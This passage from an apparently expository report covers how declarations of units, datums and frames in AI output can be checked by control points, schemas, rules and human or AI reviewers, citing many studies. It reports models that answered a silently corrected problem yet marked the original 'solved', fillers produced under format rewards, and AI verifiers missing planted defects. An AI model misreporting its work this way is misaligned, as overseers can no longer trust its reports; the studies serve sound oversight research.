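For formal proofs, *LeanMarathon* (2026) assigns this check to an AI reviewer before proving begins. The reviewer compares the intended theorem, the text stored in the project and the Lean statement, and it may report mismatches but not edit anything. Eigner and colleagues have an AI translate each artifact literally back into a sentence, such as "the code checks the identity for a=2, b=3 only". Bastounis and colleagues point out that the translation can itself be wrong, so it is only evidence of what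 the artifact says. AI reviewers also raise many false alarms. In Ammanamanchi and colleagues' test on 92 problems, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the faults, but only 24% of its warnings were correct.

Eigner and colleagues add a perturbation test, which is well suited to detecting boilerplate declarations. The overseer changes one declared item and reruns the calculation. If a program's output stays the same when its declared input unit changes from metres to feet, the program does not use the declaration. Neither method helps much if the model measured every height from a bolt and called it sea level, because the numbers contain no information about the real sea level.

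**Testing a control point** brings in a fact from outside. Surveyors use the term for a marked point with known coordinates, and the same idea works for any calculation:

1. The overseer chooses an input whose correct answer is already known.
2. The input goes through the whole process, including every file and conversion.
3. The overseer compares the result with the known answer and looks for a familiar ratio or difference.

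If the orbiter's teams had tested a firing of 4.45 N·s, the file would have shown 1.00, and they could have identified the unit from the ratio. The factored polynomial fails a similar test at x = 0.

One point may reveal an error without identifying it. In the flood plan, a wall stated as 12.40 is 3.78 m above sea level. The plan could be in feet, or it could be in metres above a mark 8.62 m below sea level. A second point, at a true height of 5.00 m, separates the two:

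| Frame of the plan | Wall at 3.78 m | Second point at 5.00 m |
|---|---|---|
| Feet above sea level | 12.40 | 16.40 |
| Metres above the low mark | 12.40 | 13.62 |

In general, if the stated number x depends on the true height v as x = av + b, two points give the scale

a = (x₂ − x₁) / (v₂ − v₁),

and the offset is then b = x₁ − av₁. For the plan in feet, a is 4.00 / 1.22 ≈ 3.28, the number of feet in a metre. A flat map needs three points that do not lie on one line, because a map flipped like a mirror image can still fit two.

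The control points must also be ones where the suspected error would show. A firing of zero impulse is zero in both units, and a location with equal coordinates looks the same after the axes are swapped. The overseer should hide the known values from the model if it might fit its answer to the test. With those precautions, a control point can catch all three failures, because the comparison does not depend on the declaration. However, it does not check the parts of the output it leaves untested, and new designs often lack a case with a known answer.

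**Converting to a second frame and back** tests whether a conversion can be undone. At Laufenburg, a German height of 320.00 m should have become a Swiss height of 320.27 m. Suppose a model subtracts the 0.27 m by mistake and gets 319.73 m. If it reverses its own conversion, it adds 0.27 m and returns to 320.00 m, so the test passes despite the error. If a separate, trusted program converts the Swiss figure back, it subtracts 0.27 m and gets 319.46 m, and the 54 cm discrepancy reveals the wrong sign. The conversion back therefore needs different software, and even then the test cannot show that the original height was a German one.

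**A second derivation** is the most demanding remedy, because somebody has to solve the problem again. Eigner and colleagues give two rules to keep the derivations independent. The overseer freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, and each tool's version must come from that list, never from another tool's code. Otherwise a misreading in one version would spread to the others.

One example is the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The claim omits part of its frame, whether 0.37 is exact or rounded, so the system tested both readings. The true maximum is 1/e ≈ 0.3679. Lean and the Wolfram Language, a system for symbolic mathematics, each refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one. MATLAB, a numerical and symbolic program, found the value but could not show that it was the maximum. The author still has to choose which reading the paper meant.

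In this trial one AI wrote the code for all three tools, and Eigner and colleagues acknowledge that it could have made the same misreading three times. Using different models would reduce this risk, but perhaps not by much. On 456 of Wu and Xiao's questions, GPT-6 Astra was wrong 18.2% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 28.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 5% of the questions. But DeepSeek also missed 78% of the questions that GPT-6 Astra missed, so both were wrong on about 14%. For a similar reason, *M2F* (2026), a system that translates textbooks into Lean, uses AI reviewers only to sort statements, and has a human expert compare the theorems it will be tested on with the source.

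When two derivations disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement does not show which. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators had this kind of evidence before the craft reached Mars. Their Doppler-only solutions put it closer to the planet than their other solutions did. It was in fact closer than those other solutions indicated, but the team continued the mission without finding out why the solutions differed.

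## Declarations as required fields in structured output

An overseer can compare a declaration with an artifact only if the model wrote a declaration and put it where the overseer can find it. The simplest method is to ask for one in the prompt, but the model may leave it out or bury it in a paragraph. A client can instead use software that prevents the model, as it writes, from producing a reply without a declaration, and a developer can train the model to include one. These methods mostly control whether a declaration is present and have much less effect on whether it is true.

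### How software enforces a schema

Most of this software works with JSON, a text format that gives every value a named field, such as "unit": "m". A schema lists the fields a reply must have and what each may contain. If the client makes "unit" a required field, a reply without a unit is invalid.

A program can check this afterward and ask again if the reply is invalid. Constrained decoding stops the model from writing an invalid reply in the first place. Language models write one token at a time, and the software steps in at each one:

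1. The model gives every possible next token a probability.
2. The software works out which tokens the schema allows at that point and sets the probability of all others to zero.
3. It scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and the next token comes from those.

If p is the original probability of an allowed token and Z is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens, the new probability is p / Z. Suppose a model filling in a unit gives "metres" a probability of 50%, "m" 30%, "ft" 10% and everything else 10%. The schema allows only "m" and "ft", so Z is 0.4. The probability of "m" becomes 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%, and that of "ft" becomes 25%.

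Constrained decoding is effective at producing the right format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) found in *The Format Tax* that it raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2% in open-weight models.

The client also has to choose the allowed values carefully. If the schema accepts only metres and international feet, a model that finds US survey feet in its source has no correct value to choose. If the schema accepts only metres, the field is the same in every reply and gives no information about the source's unit. An "unknown" option at least lets the model report that the source gives no unit.

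### A valid reply with the wrong height

Suppose the survey point is the one in BKG's Bad Säckingen example, and a client wants its position in the official German systems. The table shows a short schema and a model's reply. All the values except the height are invented.

| Field | What the schema allows | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| crs | An EPSG code | EPSG:25832 |
| vertical_datum | DHHN2016, LN02 or unknown | DHHN2016 |
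| axis_order | "east, north" or "north, east" | east, north |
| unit | m, ft or unknown | m |
| survey_date | A date | 2026-05-12 |
| coordinates | Two numbers | 421000.00, 5266800.00 |
| height | A number | 300.79 |

EPSG:25832 is a map grid in metres that covers the area, DHHN2016 is the current German height system, and LN02 is the official Swiss one. Every field has an allowed value, so the reply is valid. But 300.79 m is the point's height in LN02, which is 31 cm more than its height in DHHN2016, the system the model declared.

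The schema cannot detect this, because both heights are numbers. A surveyor who knows the point's official height could detect it, and may recognise 31 cm as the difference between the two countries' height systems.

### How often valid output is wrong

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between valid and correct output. The researchers gave 21 models a source text, a question and a schema, then compared every value in the replies with the right answer. The sources were Wikipedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all converted to text beforehand.

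All 21 models produced valid JSON more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. The best scores were 83.0% on the Wikipedia passages, 67.2% on the scanned documents and 23.7% on the meetings. In one meeting, the speakers gave a product's target age group as 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which is also valid under a schema that requires text.

Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. Singh and colleagues counted "United States" as wrong if the expected answer was "American", and took points off correct lists that were in a different order. They also turned off the models' reasoning where they could, which may have lowered the scores further. Exact matching would be fairer for a declared frame, since similar codes such as EPSG:25832 and EPSG:25833 refer to different grids.

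Enforcing the schema made little difference to accuracy. When Singh and colleagues tried it with three models on the meeting transcripts, the share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 percentage points. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that take orders, with changes of −1.7 to +4.3 points across four models. It recommends that a separate program check each order against the business's rules before the agent acts on it.

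Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested tool calls, in which a model writes a structured request for another program to carry out. For Qwen3-8B, enforcing a schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Two other models already wrote only valid calls, and enforcement did not improve their accuracy.

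A declaration should also be short. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on filling in schemas from PDF documents, and none produced a valid reply for a financial schema with 369 fields. The number of fields and output length predicted failure better than nesting depth. These models are no longer the newest, and the survey schema has only seven fields, but a full description of a height system would be considerably longer.

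### Why the declaration should come first

A model chooses each token based on the text before it. If it writes "unit: ft" and then a height, the declared unit can influence the number. If it writes the height first, the unit declaration may still be accurate, but it comes too late to prevent an error in the number.

This distinction is less clear for models that reason before they reply, because they may choose a frame before writing either field. The client should also check that the software preserves the order of the fields, since the JSON standard assigns no meaning to it.

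Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, tested the effect of an earlier field. Models had to sort 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The categories had made-up names like "tomil", so the models had to rely on the definitions in the schema. Lin then added a required field for reasoning before the label:

| Model | Label only | Reasoning field first |
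|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.1% | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.8% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning on | 81.7% | 99.2% |

Even Sonnet 4.6, which could already reason before its reply, improved by 17.5 points. Lin does not report a test with the reasoning field after the label, but the field could hardly have helped there, because the model would already have chosen the label.

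Lee and colleagues found that Nemotron 3 Nano often committed too early in free-form answers to logic puzzles, beginning by filling in a table before it had worked through all the clues. A JSON format with a reasoning field made it work through the clues first, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 8 points.

These results are about free-text reasoning, though, and a frame declaration is mostly a few short codes. In Song and colleagues' MOOSE experiments, models that wrote a contract first did not make clearly fewer errors. A better field order for the survey point might be a text field in which the model quotes the passage that specifies the frame, then the declared frame, then the coordinates.

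The frame should also appear in only one place. Each field in a schema can carry a description, which the model receives along with the prompt. Lin put correct definitions in the prompt but gave each category in the schema another category's definition. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.5% to 7.1% and GPT-5.5's from 100% to 73.3%, while GPT-5.4's did not fall. If the prompt specifies metres and the schema's description specifies feet, the result may therefore depend on the model.

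### What a required format costs

Requiring a format can make answers less accurate. Lee and colleagues gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared free-form answers with answers in JSON and three other formats. All six open-weight models lost accuracy on average. The loss was 0.9 to 6.6 points when the prompt only asked for the format, and 2.3 to 8.7 points when software also enforced it.

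Three recent closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) gained 1.2 to 2.5 points on average when the prompt asked for a format. Enforcing the format with software was also harmless or helpful for two of them, but GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics fell by 59 points when the enforced format was XML, which marks fields with tags. It often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation.

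The open-weight models recovered most of the loss when they reasoned first. In one test, they answered freely and then converted their answer to the required format. Compared with answering directly in the format, this significantly improved results in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them in two, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the models think in a hidden scratchpad before a single reply improved results in 43 combinations and worsened them in 11.

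Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, reach a more favourable conclusion about enforcement. They tested open-weight models with and without constrained decoding, keeping the prompt and output format the same, and found that enforcement maintained or improved accuracy. The largest gains, of up to 17.4%, came from rules about the answer's content, such as one task's requirement that the answer be exactly four letters.

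They also prove that if the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the schema allows the correct answer, the answer's probability changes from p to p / Z. Since Z is at most 1, the probability cannot fall.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Lee and colleagues measure the total loss from requiring a format instead of a free-form answer, while Nguyen and colleagues measure only the effect of enforcing a format that the prompt already requests. Both attribute most of the loss to the prompt. In Lee and colleagues' main comparison, asking for the format lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6.

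They also score answers differently. Lee and colleagues try to recover the answer from a reply that breaks the format, whereas Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it. To see why this matters, suppose metres is the correct unit in the earlier example. Before enforcement, the model writes "metres" 50% of the time and "m" 30% of the time. Afterward, it writes "m" 75% of the time and never writes "metres". Accuracy falls from 80% to 75% if the grader accepts both spellings, but rises from 30% to 75% if the grader accepts only "m".

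Two other studies do find large performance losses from enforcement itself. Verma gave three models 200 school mathematics problems. Asking for JSON raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third, Llama-3.1-8B. Enforcing the JSON format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, turn meeting requests into calendar entries. All its entries were valid whether or not software enforced the schema, but enforcement cut the share that were correct from 91.5% to 48.0%. Almost all the failures were wrong durations. For one 30-minute meeting, the model gave the correct date, time, attendee and topic but a duration of 180 minutes.

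Nguyen and colleagues' proof does not rule out such losses because it covers only the final answer, after the reasoning is fixed. If the software also applies the schema to the reasoning, the model may reach a different answer, which can be better or worse. In Ray's test the entries were already valid, so blocking invalid ones should have changed nothing. The enforced schema may have required a different layout or order of fields from the one the model would have produced without it.

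The safest way to require a frame declaration is probably to let the model reason freely and enforce the schema only on the final reply. Ray recommends much the same, "reason free, constrain late". Any loss in performance is likely to be small with a strong recent model, but it varies so much between models that clients should measure it on the one they plan to use.

### Training a model to declare its frame

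Reinforcement learning can reward a model for the format of its replies as well as for correct answers. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) describes this training as the main alternative to constrained decoding for getting JSON that fits a schema. *RL-Struct* (2025), for example, rewards a model for valid JSON and for including every required field. Without the second reward, the model left fields out.

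As with constrained decoding, the format improves more than the content. In *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of structured output from images, reinforcement learning clearly raised the share of replies that fit the schema but made the values only slightly more accurate. A reward for format can also encourage boilerplate. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) points out that such a reward cannot distinguish an explanation based on the prompt from generic filler, and so adds an AI judge to score the content.

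Some recent work rewards consistent units. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model to find formulas that fit data and gives no reward to formulas with inconsistent dimensions. In *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), an AI judge gives a point for the correct unit, separately from the points for the physical principle and the answer. Neither rewards a consistent datum, axis order or sign convention, and little published work seems to do so.

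Rewarding a model for consistent units does not necessarily improve its answers. In *Physics-R1*, Yang (2026) compared two rewards for training a model on physics problems. One depended only on whether the final answer was correct. The other added smaller terms for format, consistent dimensions, well-formed formulas and respect for conservation laws. Training with the correctness-only reward produced higher scores on three of four sets of open-ended problems, by up to 8.9 points, and tied on the fourth.

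Yang's explanation has to do with how training compares replies. The model makes 16 attempts at each problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Each attempt's score is

(reward − average reward) / standard deviation.

Suppose all 16 answers are wrong, but eight earn 0.1 for consistent units. The average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so those eight score +1 and the others −1. The scores would be the same if eight answers were right and earned 1 while the other eight were wrong and earned 0. Training therefore favours a wrong answer with consistent units as strongly as it would favour a right answer in that second case. Because the experiment added four terms at once, it does not show how much harm the unit term did on its own.

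Even after training, a model can get the units right far more often than the answer. In *A Verifier-Guided Explainable Reasoning Framework* (2026), the trained model's units were consistent in 89.2% of physics problems, but it got only 49.7% of the plain numerical answers right and 6.3% of those in scientific notation.

### Impossible problems reported as solved

A required field can hide a problem that the model has detected. In *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair consisted of a valid problem and a version in which one changed value or assumption made the situation impossible, such as a beam loaded beyond what it can carry or a turbine disk spinning faster than its burst speed. Two independent solvers checked every problem and had to agree on each numerical answer to one part in a million.

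The prompt contained no warning that a problem might be flawed. Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", and a reply counted as a rejection if its status was "cannot solve" or a required answer was missing.

Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected only two. Skill at solving problems only partly explains the difference. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 of a separate set of 25 valid problems, three more than GPT-5.5, but it rejected only seven flawed problems and GPT-5.5 rejected 28. The valid versions of the flawed problems also showed that some rejections had nothing to do with a flaw. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 valid problems and 10 flawed ones, and the only reason it gave each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

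In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. The loads lift the beam's left end by 3.49 mm. The flawed version includes a gauge reading that puts this end 2.84 mm lower than before. Four models handled it differently:

- GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and chose "cannot solve".
- Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out, but then ignored the gauge, solved the problem without it and chose "solved".
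- Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 used the reading in its calculation without questioning it.

Fable 5.1's response was typical of three recent models. Fable 5.1, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as "solved".

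An engineer could see what the model had done by reading any of these 11 replies in full, but a program that read only the status would count all 11 problems as solved. Six of the replies also explained the correction in a structured reason field, which a program could have read, but the other five mentioned it only in the prose.

Yang and Wang then changed the status field for four Claude models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking for the type of defect and a reason. The prompt still did not tell the models to check for flaws. The table compares this version with a new run of the original. Sonnet 5's figures cover only 16 pairs because a usage limit interrupted its run.

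| Model | Flawed problems rejected | Valid problems solved | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 12 → 30 of 30 | 28 → 30 of 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 of 30 | 24 → 19 of 30 | 8 → 19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 of 30 | 29 → 25 of 30 | 26 → 25 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 → 15 of 16 | 11 → 7 of 16 | 0 → 7 |

With the new field, rejections rose significantly for every model except Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve. Opus 5 also solved more valid problems, but the other three models solved fewer. The number of pairs in which a model got both versions right fell slightly for Sonnet 5.5 and rose substantially for the other three.

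The new field probably did more than give the models a better word. In most of its earlier failures, Opus 4.8 had not mentioned the flaw, so asking for a defect type may have prompted it to look for one. The experiment changed the label, the defect type and the reason together, so it cannot separate their effects.

The results also varied between runs. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in three earlier runs but 12 in the new run of the original version, and Yang and Wang could not determine why. Eight of the 12 failures by the three recent models came from the beam-and-gauge problems, where ignoring one bad reading is a natural repair. AI raters, not engineers, judged whether a reply had stated the flaw.

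The survey schema has the same weakness as the original status field. If the source calls a height German in one place and Swiss in another, the model can choose DHHN2016, mention the conflict in its prose and still return a valid reply. "Unknown" is not quite right, since the source names a datum. Before the coordinates, the client could add a required field that describes the source's frame as "stated", "assumed", "missing" or "contradictory", with a reason. The client would need to test this field on sound surveys as well as faulty ones, in case it leads the model to reject good data or make more mistakes with that data.

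## How reviewers use a declaration

Even a true declaration prevents an error only if an overseer compares it with the artifact and acts on the result. This is the fourth premise. People are only moderately good at this kind of checking. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a paper on human error in spreadsheets, reports that inspectors working alone catch 50% to 60% of errors in software and spreadsheets, while teams can catch about 80% in spreadsheets. Noticing a problem may not be enough either, as the unresolved warnings on Mars Climate Orbiter show.

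A correct declaration gives the reviewer a head start, but a wrong one may lead them to repeat the mistake.

### Programmers and suggested units

Ore, Elbaum and colleagues measured both effects in *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden* (2018). They recruited 71 people with programming experience through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and asked them to work out the units of variables in robot code. The 20 code samples were 4 to 57 lines long. Each question highlighted one variable, and the participant chose its unit from a menu of 21 options, including "no units" and "other". One sample multiplied a speed by a time to get a variable called delta_x, so the right answer was metres.

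Some questions came with no suggestion, some with the correct unit as a suggestion, and some with a wrong unit picked at random. Every suggestion carried the note "Might not be correct". The table shows how many answers were right. Ore and colleagues grouped the questions by how well people did on them without a suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
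| Easy | 25 of 28 (89%) | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
| Medium | 41 of 80 (51%) | 65 of 84 (77%) | 21 of 74 (28%) |
| Hard | 5 of 30 (17%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 8 of 35 (23%) |
| All | 71 of 138 (51%) | 103 of 142 (73%) | 39 of 137 (28%) |

Without a suggestion, a correct answer took 136 seconds on average. A wrong suggestion hurt about as much as a correct one helped. Of the 98 wrong answers that followed a wrong suggestion, 30 repeated it. The other 68 were 50% of all answers given after a wrong suggestion. With no suggestion, people got almost the same share wrong (49%), so copying could account for nearly all of the drop in accuracy.

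The harm was greatest on easy questions, where people would usually have found the right unit by themselves. The grouping exaggerates this a little, because a question counted as easy only if the people who saw no suggestion happened to do well on it.

If people treat a declared unit as they treated these suggestions, a wrong declaration may be worse for a reviewer than no declaration. Suppose an AI model declares units for 1,000 variables and gets 900 right. At the rates in the experiment, a reviewer who sees the declarations ends up with the right unit for 685 variables: 657 of the 900 and 28 of the other 100. A reviewer who sees no declarations gets only 510 right, but that includes 51 of the 100 that the model got wrong. Declarations can therefore make a reviewer more accurate overall but less likely to catch the model's errors.

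The experiment is only a rough guide to professional review. The participants were online workers labelling unfamiliar code, and three quarters had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems. Ore and colleagues expect trained developers, and people working on their own code, to do better, although experience made no significant difference among the 71 participants. The wrong suggestions were also random, so many must have looked implausible, whereas an AI model that mistakes feet for metres makes a more plausible error.

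*An Empirical Study on Type Annotations*, a later version with 97 developers, again found that developers were 51% accurate and took about two minutes per correct answer. A single suggestion again helped when it was right and harmed when it was wrong, but showing three suggestions kept the benefit without the harm. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), however, found that people shown a model's two best answers adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A list of alternatives probably helps most when it includes the right answer.

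### Business users and AI analyses

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) gave reviewers warnings and incentives that might make them more careful. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals to assess eight analyses of a fictional television company's sales. An AI model had written and run the code, and the participants read a plain-language explanation of its methods and results. Each task carried a warning that the AI often made mistakes. Participants had to restate the AI's method before criticising it, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of $8 in pay.

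Participants still did not catch any flaw consistently, and all ten overlooked some that could have led to a bad business decision. Spotting many of these required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants did not notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays.

One of the flaws was a missing reference frame. The AI gave the accuracy of its sales forecasts as a mean squared error of about 133,936,095, with no unit. Squaring the errors also squares their unit, so a reader has to take the square root to get an error of about 11,573 in whatever unit the company counts its sales. The reader also needs a baseline, such as average weekly sales, to judge whether the forecasts are any good. A marketing associate who reviewed this analysis saw no "obvious deficiencies" in the method, but a chief marketing officer was more suspicious and complained that "we're just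 supposed to trust the results".

Participants noticed explicit mistakes more often than omissions. A required field for the unit and baseline might help, since it would turn an omission into a visible blank or a statement somebody can dispute.

Virk and Liu then showed 18 people new analyses, with the method broken into separate steps. In half of the analyses, each step also came with two alternatives the AI could have chosen. The clearest improvement was on a task that asked about prices between $800 and $1,200, where the AI had tested only one price. With the original format, five of ten people noticed. With separate steps alone, eight of nine did, but only four of nine did when they also saw alternatives. On four other tasks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. These groups are too small to settle whether alternatives help, but the pricing task suggests that a short, separate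 statement is easy to compare with the client's request.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for writing tasks. Before accepting or rejecting the work, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered "what if" questions about changing a step, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both was not clearly better than doing one. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a client should not choose a review format by asking reviewers which they prefer.

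Writing tasks differ from drawings and calculations, but the result supports asking the reviewer a question about the declared frame, such as "What is this height measured from, and where is that stated in the source?" To answer, the reviewer has to look at the declaration and the source rather than approve the declaration without reading it.

### AI reviewers and a wrong record

No published experiment seems to have had engineers review the same drawing or calculation with a correct frame, a wrong one and none. The nearest equivalent tests AI reviewers on a different kind of declaration, whether a document is still in force. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) showed four models answers that cited internet standards. In some answers, a newer standard had already replaced the one cited. The models could see the titles, dates and summaries of both documents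 but no direct mention of the replacement, so they had to infer it.

Sometimes the models also received a line from a record of replacements. Shah and colleagues deleted half the entries from this record, so it listed 24 replaced standards as "in force". The table shows how many of these 24 faulty citations each model caught.

| AI reviewer | No record | Record says "in force" | Same line, labelled an unverified note | Same line, with a warning that the record is incomplete |
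|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four models did worse with the faulty record than with no record. When the record was correct, they caught 47 or 48 of 48 faulty citations, but a lookup in the record would have caught all 48. A model that follows the record this closely adds little to the lookup, and it fails on many of the cases where a second opinion would be useful.

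Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded" made the line accurate, but it still misled the models, which caught only 0 to 11 of the 24. Labelling the line as unverified or adding a warning worked much better for every model except Gemma. However, the models' false alarms also returned. Of 48 standards that a later document had updated but not replaced, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged none with the plain record, ten with the unverified note, and eight with no record. With the note, it seems to have gone back to ignoring the record, even though the record was right about all 48.

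The reply format may explain some of the models' failures to report that the record and the documents disagreed. When Shah and colleagues later gave them the option to report this, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24 faulty citations, but no other model did so for more than three. Similarly, Yang and Wang found that some models reject more flawed problems when the status field includes "flawed".

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found a similar weakness in AI judges that check the values agents send to other programs, such as the ID of a rental car. For each of 59 wrong values, they added passages from the agent's history that contained the same value. Three of the four judges each accepted 28 to 49 of the wrong values, but the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

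The judges also rejected correct values if nothing they were shown stated that value as the answer. They did this even when the value was a default printed in the program's documentation, if the user had not mentioned it. Seven judges accepted such defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than correct values that appeared in the conversation. Repeating the default made little difference, but for 142 of these values, a note explaining why the default applied raised acceptance to between 73% and 88%.

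An AI reviewer might wrongly reject a frame that a standard fixes in advance, because such a frame is a kind of default. "Longitude first, because the file is GeoJSON" may therefore be a better declaration than "longitude first".

Ma and colleagues' remedy is to have a separate model read the agent's full history and, without seeing the agent's proposed value, write down what the value should be and where it comes from. In one test, when the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view, the judges did no better than chance at telling right values from wrong ones. With the independently written reference, the judges scored the right value above a wrong one about 98% to 99.6% of the time. To check a declared frame, the second model would read the client's request and the source data, but not the first model's declaration.

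### Rule checkers and AI verifiers

A rule can compare a declaration with an artifact without being influenced by how plausible either looks. Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, compared the two kinds of reviewer on computer networks. AI agents changed the settings of routers, and a system called EvidenceNet then collected readings from the routers into a dossier to establish whether the change had worked. Zhang and colleagues took six sound dossiers and made four altered copies of each, with one visible defect per copy:

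- a snapshot that was out of date;
- output attributed to a command that nobody had declared;
- a reading that a later reading contradicted;
- a summary from monitoring software presented as raw output from a router.

Several of these defects are false declarations about where or when a reading was taken. Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered dossiers and the six sound ones. Each verifier judged every dossier three times and gave the same verdict each time, so repeating the check did not help. A small program with rules for these four defects rejected all 24 altered dossiers and accepted the six sound ones.

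This was an easy test for the program, since Zhang and colleagues wrote its rules for the defects they had planted. EvidenceNet's regular automatic checks had passed all 24 altered dossiers because nobody had written rules for those defects. The comparison supports using rules for errors that a client can describe exactly in advance, but it does not show how to catch unexpected ones.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Beyond fabrication*, using errors that AI agents made on their own. They tried to trace numbers in research papers written by the agents to the agents' own result files. Of 211 numbers that reported a result, people judged 53 to be unsupported. Only six of these had no source in the files. The other 47 appeared there but belonged to something else, such as a different experiment or a baseline model. One paper gave 1.57 as a ratio, but the only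 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

Searching the files for each number therefore misses most of these errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which works in three steps:

1. It finds every value in the result files that rounds to the number in the paper.
2. It compares the words around the number with the labels attached to each matching value, and scores the overlap.
3. It repeats the search for ten nearby false numbers. It certifies the original only if its score reaches a set threshold and beats all ten.

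One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the checker certified the number because a result file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". Another paper reported a result of 0.1000, which matched 24 values in the files, but the best match was a setting from a configuration file, so the checker did not certify it. Certification depends largely on the labels here, and an agent that wrote a full unit and description beside every saved value would probably make more of its numbers traceable.

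Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave the same evidence to an AI verifier, Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the strict checker accepted seven. But the AI verifier recognised about 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers in a typical paper. In a sample the team kept for the final test, 19 of the 31 numbers the checker did not certify were traceable. Uncertified numbers therefore can't be assumed false, and a client who rejected them all would discard a lot of good work.

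The checker and the AI verifier do better together. In a test on numbers not used to tune the checker, both accepted the same 52, and 51 of these were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the checker certify what it can and using the AI verifier to sort the rest for a person to review.

AI verifiers have missed similar problems. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), researchers planted errors in a table of information taken from other studies and asked a model to check it. The model failed to detect two swapped columns and swapped rows, and it cited page numbers in support of the misplaced entries. A rule could catch a date in a column for names, but not every swap of latitude and longitude.

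A verifier can also miss errors in the declaration itself. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3 Codex judged formal specifications (exact statements of what a program must do) that it had written itself. It accepted 49 of the 191 specifications that test cases had shown to be wrong. The test cases work like control points because they check a specification against known answers.

### Dividing the work between rules and people

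These results suggest using rules for every comparison that a client can write down exactly, and having people answer the questions that depend on the purpose of the work. The table applies this division to some of the declarations from earlier sections.

| Declared item | What a rule can check | What a person has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | It is on the allowed list and fits the rest of the calculation | What an ambiguous source meant |
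| Height datum | A known point comes out at its official height | Whether the project needs that datum |
| Order of datums on a drawing | No letter appears twice | Which edge the part mounts against |
| Baseline | The named run contains the stated value | Whether the comparison is fair |
| Survey date | It falls within the client's limit | Whether the site has changed since |

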